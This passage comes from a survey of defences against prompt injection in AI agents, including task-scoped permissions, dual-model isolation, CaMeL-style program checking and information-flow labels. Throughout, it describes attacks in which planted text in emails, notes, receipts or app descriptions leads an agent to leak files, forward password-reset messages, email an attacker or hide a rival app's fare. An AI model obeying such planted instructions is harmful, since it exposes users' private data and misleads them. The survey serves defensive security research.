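Phone permissions have the same mismatch. Android can let an application read mail, but the permission doesn't depend on what the user has just asked for. *Who Grants the Agent Power?* (Cai, Yao and colleagues, October 2025) proposes AgentSentry, a system that ties permissions to the task. It translates the user's command into a structured description, then builds a temporary policy from security templates written in advance. Each rule names an agent, a resource, an operation and the task it belongs to. AgentSentry refuses anything the policy doesn't allow, and withdraws the permissions when the task ends.

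The AgentSentry paper reports one test, on an Android emulator. A user asked the agent to register for an application, which required fetching a verification code from an email. The policy let the agent read mail from the application's domain for a short time, but not send any. The email contained the code and an instruction to send private messages to an attacker. Without AgentSentry, the agent followed the instruction, but with it the agent completed the registration and could not send the messages. This shows that the approach can work, but not how often. Templates suit common jobs such as registration better than requests nobody anticipated.

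Some tasks need more permissions partway through. Under Parkinson and colleagues' "elastic least privilege," an assistant has a small set of permanent permissions and can lease others from a range that its owner has set. Each lease uses up part of a budget that refills slowly, and the leased permission expires automatically. Ordinary software enforces these rules, but the planner can also see how much of the budget each lease uses, so it can choose a way to do the job that uses less or give a permission back early.

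The price per minute depends on how much the assistant could do and how close it is to a forbidden combination:

price = s × Σ (h × w)

The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier s comes from Meta's Rule of Two. It is 1.5 if the session has involved one of the three risky properties and 3 if it has involved two, and the system always refuses the third. A coding assistant that has read public comments, which are untrusted, is charged 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute to read the project's code. Permission to write to that public project adds a second property, which raises the charge for both permissions to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute.

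In a simulation, an attacker plants a comment instructing the assistant to collect its user's private code and publish it. The assistant leases eight private projects for 11 to 18 minutes each before its budget runs out. It never gets permission to publish, even after the leases end, because the private code may still be in its context. However, Parkinson and colleagues picked the numbers to illustrate the model, and they say the simulation isn't an empirical result.

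Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues have since tested one part of the idea, without leases or limits. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), they gave eight models 544 tasks, each with three ordinary tools and three needlessly powerful ones. Any of the six could do the job, but the ordinary tools failed on the first try. Labelling each tool with its level of power reduced premature use of the powerful ones by up to 19.3 percentage points. On most models, though, the labels mainly delayed the switch to powerful tools until every ordinary tool had failed once. With an added instruction to prefer the least powerful tool, the share of tasks completed without a powerful one rose from 18.8% to 51.1% in the best case. The test included no attacker, and a hijacked model could ignore the labels, so Parkinson and colleagues recommend them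 in addition to enforcement.

| Design | Who or what sets the permissions | What software enforces | Test | Attack success | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model, from the request; expansions need approval | Tools and the values passed to them | AgentDojo and ASB | 39.9% to 1.0%; 70.3% to 3.9% | Roughly unchanged |
| MiniScope | A solver, from the assistant's plan; the user approves | OAuth scopes | Synthetic requests for ten real applications | Not measured | Not measured; 1–6% more running time |
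| AgentSentry | Software, from templates and the request | Operations on named resources, until the task ends | One demonstration on an emulator | The one attack failed | The one task succeeded |
| Elastic least privilege | The owner sets a range; the assistant requests leases | Budget, expiry and forbidden combinations | Illustrative simulation | Not measured | Not measured |

### Policies that allow too much or too little

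Enforcing a correct policy seems to be easier than deriving one. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) reports an experiment in which, after exposure to an attack, agents with broad credentials carried out 1,649 requests that went beyond their task, while agents with credentials limited to the task carried out none. But the researchers supplied those limits, and in practice a model may have to work them out.

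A low attack success rate can hide a bad policy, because if the assistant never proposes a harmful call, the test doesn't show whether the policy would have allowed it. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests defences directly. It takes AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and generates 3,551 different tool calls, some necessary for the task and some not. It then presents each call to five defences and records which defences allow it.

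In one task, the assistant must read a landlord's notice of a rent increase of 100 and raise the standing order from 1,100 to 1,200. Progent allowed the correct amount, but also 12,000, 0 and 0.01, whether Claude Sonnet 5 or Haiku 4.5 wrote the policy. AC4A, in which a model writes one policy per task, allowed all four amounts with Sonnet and refused all four with Haiku. Sonnet's policy would let an attacker empty the account, and Haiku's would stop the assistant from paying the new rent. Permission Assistant, which has a model judge each call separately, was correct on all four amounts with either model.

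That is only one task, but it shows that a defence can have a low attack success rate and still permit a ruinous payment. A defence can also complete more tasks without allowing more unnecessary calls. Two of the defences Sharma and colleagues tested left almost the same amount of unneeded power available, yet one had a task completion rate 37 percentage points higher.

Policies can go wrong for several reasons. The user's request may be vague, as when the amount appears only in the landlord's notice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that there may be more than one way to divide a request into parts that need permission, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended. Tools can also be hard to tell apart. Most of the attacks that got past Progent on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those the task needed.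 Handwritten rules stopped all of these attacks, but few users would want to write rules for every errand.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that text planted in a tool's result could lead Progent to relax its own restrictions when it updates a policy. The solver is a good defense against this as long as someone refuses the bad expansions of permissions. Refusing every expansion automatically is safer, but then the assistant can't finish Alice's to-do list.

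### Permission to send which mail?

Many systems can't express the right limit even when the user has stated it clearly, as with the "send money" permission in Alhindi's tests. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that an OAuth scope can allow an agent to call "transfer" but can't restrict it to "transfer $100 to Bob". Its proposed replacement, PAuth, derives permission for the specific operation from the wording of the task and puts it in a signed envelope.

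*Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) describes how a user's limit can go unenforced. A user decides that a summary may go to Alice. The assistant then receives a credential that lets it send mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid.

Wei and Xiong propose granting effects instead of access to tools. An effect records what happens, to which resource, who receives it and, where relevant, how much. For example, a grant might allow an assistant to disclose one summary to Alice and spend up to $50. Each service publishes a signed "effect contract" that lists everything a call could cause, given the values in that call. If C is the set of effects the user has granted and κ(c) is the set that call c could cause, software permits the call only if

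κ(c) ⊆ C

In one example, a user asks for an expense summary to be sent to a manager, Alice, and one of the receipts contains an instruction to copy in Bob from finance. The assistant may try to follow that instruction, but the mail service blocks sending the summary to Bob because the user granted permission to send it only to Alice, and text in a receipt can't expand that permission.

A Progent rule on the recipient of an email would have the same result here, but a limit on an effect can cover many tools. An assistant that can't email a document to a stranger might still share a link to it, post it on Slack or attach it to a calendar invitation. A rule for the mail tool wouldn't prevent any of these, but a limit on disclosing the document to the stranger would cover them all. A system can also keep a running total of effects. If two agents may each make one purchase, they can make two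 between them, so Wei and Xiong use a shared ledger that reserves the money before either agent spends it.

Wei and Xiong compared 55 existing systems against the five questions in their model: what authority the user granted, what the plan will use, who else acts, where data goes, and whether the permission is still valid. Many systems write policies, but very few track budgets or withdraw permissions across several services. Three sets of general guidance, including OpenAI's for businesses, touch on all five questions but don't give rules that software could check. No working system covers all five. Wei and Xiong chose the questions themselves, so some gaps were to be expected, but they published the full list for others to check.

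The model has not been tested in use, and its guarantee holds only if the contracts are true. If a mail service secretly forwards copies to an advertiser and its contract doesn't mention this, the check will still pass. Wei and Xiong expect contracts for many outside services to be based on documentation and observed behaviour rather than proof. Services are far from publishing such precise contracts. In a 2026 survey that Wei and Xiong cite, about 41% of 7,973 live tool servers let anyone use their tools without logging in.

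Effects don't solve the problem with the meeting notes either. A grant can list the sources that may fill in a missing detail, such as the staff directory for the manager's address in the expense example. For Bob's errand, the user could trust the address book but not the notes, and software that tracks where each value came from could enforce that choice. But this doesn't help if only the notes contain Bob's address.

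## Separating the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted content

Progent's policy model sometimes has to read a tool's result before it can update the rules, so text planted in that result could influence the update. Supporters of separation want to prevent this by dividing the work between two models. The planner sees the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never reads mail, web pages or shared files. A quarantined model reads those, but can't call any tools.

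A language model can respond only to its input, so if nothing in the planner's input came from an attacker, the attacker can't change the plan, however persuasive the planted text is or however often they send it. This holds even if the planner obeys every instruction it reads, so it needs no training to resist attacks. The hard part is getting useful work out of a planner that can't see the material it is working with.

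### Willison's dual-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a way to do this. Besides the two models, the design has a controller, which is ordinary software. The controller runs the tools, stores whatever comes back in numbered variables, and tells the planner only the variables' names. The errand for Bob would go like this:

1. The controller passes the user's request to the planner.
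2. The planner asks for the notes from the last meeting. The controller fetches them and stores them as `$VAR1`.
3. The planner asks for the name of the document Bob wanted. The controller gives `$VAR1` to the quarantined model with that question, and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
4. The planner asks for Bob's address in the same way, and the controller stores it as `$VAR3`.
5. The planner asks the controller to fetch the document named in `$VAR2` and email it to `$VAR3`. The controller fills in the real values and sends the email.

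Suppose the attacker has added a line to the notes telling the assistant to search the mailbox for password-reset messages and forward them. The quarantined model may well try to follow the instruction, but it has no tools, so it can only write odd text in its answer. That answer goes into a variable that the planner never reads. The user's task might fail, but the mailbox search does not run.

The planner must never read free text from the quarantined model, because that text could repeat the attack. Willison allows an exception for answers that the controller can check against a fixed list. If the question is whether an email is an invoice, the controller can confirm that the answer is exactly "yes" or "no" and pass it on. An attacker might turn a "no" into a "yes", but can't add anything else.

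Some systems called "dual-LLM" still let the planner read the quarantined model's output. In the version tested in *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of multi-agent systems, the quarantined model writes a summary for the planner and is told to add a warning if the content looks suspicious. The quarantined model therefore acts as a filter, and an attack that survives the summary reaches the planner. Tests of this version are weak evidence of how well the original design works.

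### The address that the planner never sees

Willison learned from the CaMeL paper that the original pattern has a flaw, which the paper demonstrates with the errand for Bob. The quarantined model gets Bob's address from notes that the attacker has edited. If the attacker's address ends up in `$VAR3`, the controller sends the document there. The attacker can also change `$VAR2`, so that Bob receives the salary spreadsheet.

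Separation also removes the chance that a capable model will question an unfamiliar address, since the planner sees only `$VAR3`.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses agents of this type with computer-checked proofs. In Dongol's model of the dual-model pattern, an injection can only corrupt the quarantined model's answer, but the corrupted answer may draw on everything that model received with the question, including secrets. For example, if the planner gives the quarantined model a stranger's email together with the user's bank statement and asks for a reply to the email, an injection in the email can put the statement's contents into the reply.

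Dongol counts a leak against an agent only if the same agent would not have leaked with a model that never obeys planted instructions. By that standard, a leak caused by a false address for Bob in the notes would probably not count, because even that model would copy the address as Bob's.

The user also sees the quarantined model's answers, so an attacker can use them to trick the user. In Willison's example, a planted instruction makes the model output encoded private data and suggest that the user paste it into a website to get a funny picture of a monkey. The controller can block links and images, but it can't stop the user from copying text. Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it would be hard to build and less pleasant to use, and because a single mistake that let untrusted text reach the planner would undo the protection.

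### How CaMeL keeps track of the address

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, keeps the two models but has the planner write a short program. The program is in a restricted version of Python, a language that current models write well. Adapting an example from Willison, the program for Bob's errand might be:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
doc_name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes, Text)
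address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes, EmailAddress)
document = fetch_document(doc_name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. It attaches a data tag to every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that each tag has two parts: Sources, which records where the value came from, and Readers, which records who may see it. The interpreter handles the five lines as follows:

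- **`notes`**: The interpreter fetches the notes. The tag records that they came from a file that other people can edit, and who can read that file.
- **`doc_name`**: The quarantined model picks out the document's name. Because the name came from the notes, it is as untrustworthy as they are, and its tag records this.
- **`address`**: The quarantined model picks out the address, which gets the same kind of tag. The program specifies that the answer must be an email address, so a paragraph of instructions would not fit. The attacker's address would, because it is a perfectly valid address.
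- **`document`**: The interpreter fetches the document. Its tag lists the people who may read it.
- **`send_email`**: Before sending anything, the interpreter runs the policy for this tool, which is a short piece of code that inspects the values and their tags.

In Willison's example, the policy allows an email only if the recipient is trusted, and CaMeL can ask the user about an unknown address. It would therefore ask before sending the document to the attacker's address, whereas the dual-model pattern would send it without asking. CaMeL would also ask about Bob's real address if the user had never approved it, because both addresses come from the same file and CaMeL has no way to distinguish the genuine one.

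The Readers part of the tag helps when the attacker changes the document's name. Bob may be a trusted recipient, but he isn't allowed to read the salary spreadsheet, so a policy that checks the recipient against the document's permitted readers can refuse to send it. A folder permission couldn't do this if the spreadsheet were in the same folder as the right document.

Dividing the work this way could also improve privacy. Finding an address in a file is easier than writing a program, so a small quarantined model could do it on the user's computer. The company that hosts the planner would then see the request but none of the user's files.

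According to Willison, CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo but that prompt injection isn't fully solved. Somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Nikolaou and colleagues count 28 of them for AgentDojo's four small simulated settings, and a real computer has far more tools. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits he hasn't fully figured out the permission system for Amazon's cloud services, and he is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about policies. Frequent approval requests add to the burden on users.

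### What a desktop assistant can plan in advance

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think it unlikely that a general-purpose agent can be reliably safe with current language models. They recommend building agents that do less. Once an agent has read untrusted input, they argue, it should be impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six patterns for achieving this:

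- **Action-selector**: The model translates a request into one of a fixed set of commands and never sees the results.
- **Plan-then-execute**: The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted.
- **Map-reduce**: A separate model, without tools, examines each document and returns a tightly restricted answer, and the system then combines the answers.
- **Dual LLM**: This is Willison's pattern.
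- **Code-then-execute**: The model writes a program, as in CaMeL.
- **Context-minimization**: The system removes the user's own words from the model's input once it has acted on them, in case the user has pasted in an attack.

One of their case studies is an operating-system assistant that organises files. A user might ask it to find all the tax-related PDFs and move them into a folder called Taxes, when an attacker has written one of the files. Three of the patterns give quite different results:

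| Pattern | How it handles the tax files | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | It runs a search that a programmer wrote in advance, so it can't judge what each file is about | Nothing, because the model reads no files |
| Plan-then-execute | It commits to using only "find" and "move" | Have it find sensitive files and put them on a public network drive |
| Map-reduce | It asks a separate model about each file, and accepts only "yes" or "no" | Get the malicious file moved into the Taxes folder |

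Map-reduce is the best of these for sorting files. Plan-then-execute has the same weakness as the "send money" permission in Alhindi's tests, because its list of tools doesn't limit the values passed to those tools.

Map-reduce needs answers too short to carry an attack, and it isn't obvious how short that is. For coding agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a quarantined model could turn untrusted documentation into a formal description, with the names of functions limited to 30 characters. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a commentary on their paper, wonders whether an attacker could do harm with a function called `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance()`. (On Unix, `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it.)

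They are more optimistic about usefulness in their study of an email and calendar assistant. They think the choice and order of actions should very rarely depend on untrusted text, so planning in advance would lose little usefulness. For example, if a user asks the assistant to tell regular collaborators about a holiday, the planner can write a loop that sends each one an email, even without their names or number.

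They are less optimistic about what the emails will contain. If the quarantined model drafts a reply to an attacker's message, planted text can make it hide private information in the draft using invisible characters, which even a careful user could miss. The draft might also contain instructions for the user's colleagues, or a new injection aimed at their assistants. Planted text can also make the model leave the most important message out of a summary for the user.

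### When the assistant has to follow what it reads

An assistant with access to a whole computer will sometimes get requests that a loop can't handle. In the example from Progent, the user asks the assistant to do whatever is on the to-do list that Alice emailed. The planner can't write that program without reading the list. A program can include branches, such as "if the flight is cancelled, look for another", but the planner has to anticipate each possibility. An attacker who controls the value that the program checks can choose which branch it takes, though only from the branches that the planner wrote.

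Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, let the user make an exception. Their system, PFI, has a trusted agent that plans and an untrusted agent that reads. The trusted agent sees placeholders such as `#DATA0` in place of untrusted text. PFI alerts the user in two situations:

- Untrusted data is about to go into a sensitive action or into the final answer. The alert shows the data, where it came from and what the agent wants to do with it, so a user would see the address from the notes before the email went to Bob.
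- The trusted agent asks to follow instructions in untrusted text, for example because the user wants to install a program according to a guide on the web. PFI shows the user the instructions, and if the user approves, the trusted agent can read them.

After an approval of the latter kind, the protection depends on whether the user understood the text, and many users won't understand a page of installation commands. But a system that never allows such approvals can't do the task.

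Kim and colleagues compared PFI with an ordinary agent on 97 AgentDojo tasks, some of them modified, and on 19 tasks involving files and shell commands. They used false data as well as planted instructions, which makes the test more relevant to the errand for Bob than the original AgentDojo.

| Measure | AgentDojo, ordinary agent | AgentDojo, PFI | File tasks, ordinary agent | File tasks, PFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
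| Tasks completed | 81% | 62% | 89% | 68% |
| Tasks in which an attack succeeded | 81% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Alerts per task | 0 | 1.49 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Average time | 5.5 seconds | 8.9 seconds | 3.2 seconds | 9.9 seconds |

Kim and colleagues counted an attack as a failure whenever PFI alerted the user, so the zeros overstate how well PFI stops attacks on its own. A user who approved every alert would have let many of those attacks through. Still, PFI raised far fewer alerts than an agent that asked about every tool call, which would have raised 4.11 per task on AgentDojo and 1.84 on the file tasks.

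The loss of completed tasks matters, but it may be temporary. Kim and colleagues examined 108 tasks, across four models, that the ordinary agent had completed and PFI had not. In 76% of them, the planner had misused the placeholders or asked the untrusted agent a badly formed question. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes. But in *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) still say that designs separating the two jobs are often less useful than ordinary agents and need extensive engineering for each task. They propose making the two agents nearly symmetric. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) extends the dual-model pattern to assistants that use the screen.

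### Checking the whole program before it runs

CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the tool call in question. By then the assistant may have spent several minutes reading files and changed things that someone now has to undo. Since the planner writes the whole program in advance, software can look for problems before running any of it. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, does this in four steps:

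1. It converts the program into a map of every path that the program could take, including both sides of each branch.
2. It marks each value as more or less trustworthy according to its origin. A value that combines several others gets the mark of the least trustworthy one.
3. A model checker, which is a program that searches such maps exhaustively, looks for a path that breaks a rule.
4. If it finds one, CaMeLoT describes that path to the planner, which rewrites the program. The check then starts again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

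In one example from Nikolaou and colleagues, the program finds Bob's address in a chat channel and sends him a message. The relevant rule is:

AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted)

AG means "at every point on every path", so the rule requires a trusted recipient wherever the program sends a direct message. The address comes from the quarantined model, so the program fails the check before any tool runs. The planner might fix a similar program for the errand by looking Bob up in the user's contacts. If his address exists only in the notes, no rewrite will satisfy the rule.

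CaMeLoT's rules can also cover the order of events, which CaMeL's can't easily do. A company could require its assistant to get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network, or to close every support ticket it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven such rules for a security team and one unsafe program to break each. CaMeLoT caught all seven programs, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the results show what CaMeLoT adds but not how often it would be needed.

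Some facts are available only while the program is running, such as who can currently open a shared file. CaMeLoT fully covers 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies and leaves the rest to CaMeL's own checks. When CaMeLoT can't determine in advance whether a value will be trustworthy, it treats the value as untrustworthy, so it blocks some programs that would have been safe.

Nikolaou and colleagues also ran both systems on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with no attacker present, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The totals below follow from their results:

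| Result | CaMeL | CaMeLoT |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 49 | 51 |
| Blocked the program | 26 | 24 |
| Ran the program, but it didn't do the task | 22 | 22 |

More than a quarter of these harmless tasks broke one of CaMeL's policies. In everyday use, the system would presumably have asked the user about some of them instead of refusing. The 22 failures occurred because the planner wrote a program that didn't do what the user wanted. Nikolaou and colleagues expect stronger models to write better programs. CaMeLoT's program repair was almost entirely turned off during this test, so allowing repairs might also improve its score.

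### Apps that describe themselves to the planner

A planner that reads no mail or files still has to know which tools exist. When an app offers actions to the assistant, the app's developer writes the description that the planner reads. If anyone can publish such an app, a malicious developer can put an instruction in the description.

Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *ACE* against IsolateGPT, an earlier design that gives each app its own isolated model and routes all communication through a central hub. They used two fictional taxi apps, MetroHail and QuickRide, and a user who wanted to know the fare for a journey. QuickRide's description included an instruction to leave MetroHail out, and the planner followed it. The user saw only QuickRide's fare and had no way of knowing that another app had been available.

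IsolateGPT also lets a model in the hub read each app's output before deciding what to do next. In another attack, QuickRide's output told the hub to report an inflated fare for MetroHail, and the hub complied. Isolating the apps from each other had little effect because the hub still followed one app's instruction when reporting the other's fare. Kim and colleagues got a similar result when they tested their own rebuilt version of IsolateGPT, with attacks succeeding in 72% of the AgentDojo tasks.

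Li and colleagues' alternative, also called ACE, hides the installed apps from the planner:

1. The planner sees only the user's request, and writes a program that uses imaginary apps. To summarise a file, it might invent a "DocumentLoader" and a "TextSummarizer".
2. Another model matches each imaginary app with an installed one. It considers every possible pair separately, so QuickRide's description can't affect the decision about MetroHail. If several combinations would work, ACE prefers one that needs fewer privileges. It also checks whether private data would reach an app without clearance for it.
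3. Ordinary software runs the program, with each app in its own container. The apps' outputs never go to a model that could act on them.

ACE never ran the attacker's app in 1,054 cases from InjecAgent, a test in which one app's output is designed to trigger another app. At best, it completed 75.2% of the users' tasks. Most of the failures came from the matching step, because an imaginary app may not match any app the user has installed.

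The test counted a task as complete if ACE chose the right app and ran it without an error. It counted an attack as successful only if ACE ran an extra app, so it did not measure whether attacks changed values. ACE can stop QuickRide from interfering with MetroHail's fare, but QuickRide can still report a false fare of its own. A malicious app could presumably also overstate its abilities so that ACE chooses it. The check on private data works only if the user has labelled the sources correctly.

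### Text that the assistant saves and reads again

Placeholders and tags protect the planner while a task is running, but the assistant also saves files that can carry untrusted text into later tasks. Suppose a user asks for a file summarizing market news. The planner handles the web pages as placeholders, and the controller writes the real text to the file. A week later, the user asks the assistant to work on the report. If the system treats files on the user's disk as trusted, any instructions that carried over from the web pages go straight to the planner.

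*DualView* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls this stored injection. The same could happen to a value. If the assistant saved the attacker's address as Bob's in the user's contacts, a policy that trusts the contacts would later accept it.

DualView keeps two versions of the user's environment. The agent's version contains placeholders wherever the text is untrusted, including in files that the agent wrote earlier. The version for people and ordinary programs contains the real text, so a user who opens a report saved by the agent doesn't find `#DATA0` where the text should be. DualView sends each tool call to the appropriate version and keeps the two synchronised. It covers the file system, the shell, the network and messages to other agents.

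DualView is a plug-in for OpenClaw, a popular personal agent that runs on the user's machine, and it doesn't require changes to OpenClaw's tools. Kim and colleagues report that it blocked every attack in their tests, including stored attacks, and that OpenClaw was nearly as useful as without protection.

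## Labelling data and checking where it flows

A planner that never sees the contents of files or web pages can't be misled by text planted in them, but it also can't do whatever is on Alice's to-do list. Information-flow control would let the assistant read almost anything, while ordinary software tracks what it has read and restricts what it does next. The assistant might be free to pay a bill if it has read only the user's own files, but after reading a stranger's web page it would need approval before paying anyone, though it could still summarise the page.

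Fixed permissions can't make this distinction, because the same action can be harmless at one moment and harmful at another. Fetching a web page is normally harmless, but not if the assistant has put part of a private contract into its address. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fixed list of permitted websites is therefore either insecure or too restrictive.

The idea is much older than language models. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, traces it to work that Dorothy Denning published in 1976, and lists several systems that now apply it to agents. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article for developers, breaks it into three steps:

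1. Every piece of data that reaches the assistant carries a label, which records how far to trust the data and who may see it.
2. Anything the assistant produces from that data gets a label at least as restrictive.
3. Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the labels with a policy. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

The model has no part in the third step. An attacker's text may persuade the model to request a payment, but this does not change the text's label.

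Dual-model isolation is a strict version of the same idea, because a quarantined model can never call a tool. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a looser version, in which a secondary agent may call tools freely until it reads untrusted data.

### Labels and the join rule

The simplest labels have two parts. The integrity part marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the confidentiality part marks it as public (L, for "low") or secret (H, for "high").

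Two levels of secrecy are often too few. A payslip and a team's product plan are both secret, but different people are allowed to read them. A label can instead list who is allowed to read the data.

When the assistant combines data from two sources, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔. This is the least restrictive label that still respects both. Trusted joined with untrusted gives untrusted, and public joined with secret gives secret. For sets of readers, the join keeps only the people who appear in both:

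{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara may read the budget, while Ben, Cara and Dev may read the hiring plan. A summary of both documents may go only to Ben and Cara, because Ann could learn about the hiring plan from it and Dev could learn about the budget.

A label can also record trust as a set of possible writers. The join of two labels then contains every writer in either set. If A, B and C can edit one file and B, C and D can edit another, any of the four could have influenced a text based on both.

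A set of labels with an order and a join of this kind is called a lattice. With two levels of trust and two of secrecy, the lattice has four labels. The label (T, L) restricts the assistant least, and (U, H) restricts it most.

Microsoft's article gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an assistant to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has written asking about them. A detector for planted instructions would find nothing wrong with either email. But once the assistant has read both, anything it writes gets the label {Alex, Priya} ⊔ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the software blocks it from replying to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco in, the label would have been {Alex, Marco} and the reply could have gone out.

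### Two policies

The most detailed study of this approach comes from a team at Microsoft. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out two basic policies:

- **Consequential actions**: The assistant may take an action that matters, such as making a payment, only if everything that influenced the decision and the values in the call is trusted.
- **Confidentiality**: The assistant may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. If R is the set of recipients and S is the set of permitted readers, the rule is R ⊆ S.

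The confidentiality policy ensures that nobody receives anything they weren't already allowed to read, but a planted instruction can still trigger an email.

Both policies need exceptions. A user may want to show a secret document to someone new, which means lowering its secrecy, or declassifying it. A system can allow this when the assistant decided to send the document before reading anything untrusted, since the decision must then have come from the user's request. This is called robust declassification. The corresponding exception for trust is endorsement, in which the system starts to treat untrusted data as trusted, for example because the user has read and vouched for it.

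### How one message taints a conversation

A language model works from everything in its conversation at once, and the software can't determine which parts influenced a particular tool call, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. The conversation's label is therefore the join of the labels of everything in it. A single untrusted email makes the whole conversation untrusted, an effect known as taint.

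In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks an assistant to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an attacker. Reading that email taints the conversation, so the policy on consequential actions blocks both the message to the attacker and the summary for the manager. If the user then asks the same assistant to delete an old file, the policy blocks that too, although the request has nothing to do with the emails.

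*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case "label explosion", where every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. It suggests using labels that estimate how much of the original information an output carries, and trusting some outside material more, such as signed documentation from a known developer. Another approach, which Costa and colleagues describe but don't use, identifies which messages influenced an answer and has the model answer again using only those messages.

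### How FIDES avoids taint

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, keeps untrusted text out of the conversation until the planner needs it. When a tool returns data that would taint the conversation, FIDES stores it in a variable, as in Willison's dual-model pattern, and leaves everything else visible. For an email, the planner might receive the sender and the date, with a variable in place of the body.

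The planner can still pass a variable to a tool or query a quarantined model about it, and the answer goes into another variable with the same taint. The main difference from Willison's pattern is that the planner can also inspect a variable, which brings its contents into the conversation and taints the conversation. The planner can read Alice's to-do list if it has to, but it then needs approval for consequential actions.

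Whether a task requires inspection depends on how far its steps depend on the data. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if a single sequence of actions would complete it whatever the mailbox and files contained. If D is the set of possible states of that data and ⟦t⟧(d) is the set of action sequences that complete task t in state d, the condition is

⋂ ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every d in D

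"Send my three latest emails to a colleague on Slack" meets this condition, because the planner can pass on the emails unread. "Summarise them and send the summary" also meets it, with help from the quarantined model. In a data-dependent task, the right actions depend on what the emails contain.

Their main example of a data-dependent task is a user who asks the assistant to check the three latest emails for a meeting request, and to create a calendar event if there is one. One email proposes a meeting on Friday at 3 p.m. with Alice and Charlie. FIDES handles it like this:

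1. The planner reads the emails, and FIDES puts them in a variable.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request, and requires a yes-or-no answer.
3. The planner inspects the answer and sees "yes".
4. The planner asks the quarantined model for the date, time and participants. This answer stays in a variable.
5. The planner calls the calendar tool with that variable.

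Strictly speaking, step 3 taints the conversation, because the "yes" came from untrusted emails. FIDES deals with this by adding a type to the label. Types are ordered by how much information they can carry: a yes or no carries one bit, a choice from a fixed list of eight options carries three, and free text has no limit. One bit is too little to hold an instruction such as "forward the mailbox", so a policy can let the planner act after seeing a yes or no. Constrained decoding enforces the type by preventing the model from producing anything else.

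An attacker could still choose the details in step 4. If the calendar sends invitations, strangers might receive one. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, add that when a policy lets a small answer through, nobody can tell from that run whether the answer was harmless or a real leak. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their tests, so the tests don't show how well these types work in practice.

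### The errand for Bob under three policies

Flow control can catch the false address, but only with the right policy. Suppose that FIDES has hidden the meeting notes in a variable. The planner then passes on Bob's address and the document's name without reading either, and its conversation remains trusted. What happens next depends on what the policy for sending email checks:

| Policy | Document to the attacker | Document to Bob, who can already read it | Document to Bob, who can't read it yet | Salary spreadsheet to Bob |
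|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the recipient's address must both be trusted | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| The recipient must already be a permitted reader | Blocked | Sent | Blocked | Blocked |
| Either the conversation is trusted or the recipient is a permitted reader | Sent | Sent | Sent | Sent |

"Blocked" can also mean that the software asks the user. The middle policy is the best of the three for this errand because the document's list of readers comes from a source that the attacker can't edit. It works without a prompt only if Bob already has access to the document, and people often email a document because the recipient doesn't have access.

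In their tests, Costa and colleagues used the last of these policies for email. They also used a version of the policy on consequential actions that checks whether the conversation is trusted but ignores the values in the call. This lets the assistant pay a bill using the account number printed on it, but would also let it pay an attacker who had changed that number. FIDES can check each value separately, so this is a weakness of the chosen policies rather than the design. A stricter policy would have required approval for many ordinary payments.

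### Leaks through the choice of actions

FIDES guarantees a property called explicit secrecy. Imagine two computers whose public data is identical but whose secrets differ, and suppose that the same sequence of steps runs on both. Explicit secrecy requires the public data to be identical afterwards as well. If g is the combined effect of the steps and =ₗ means "has the same public data as", then

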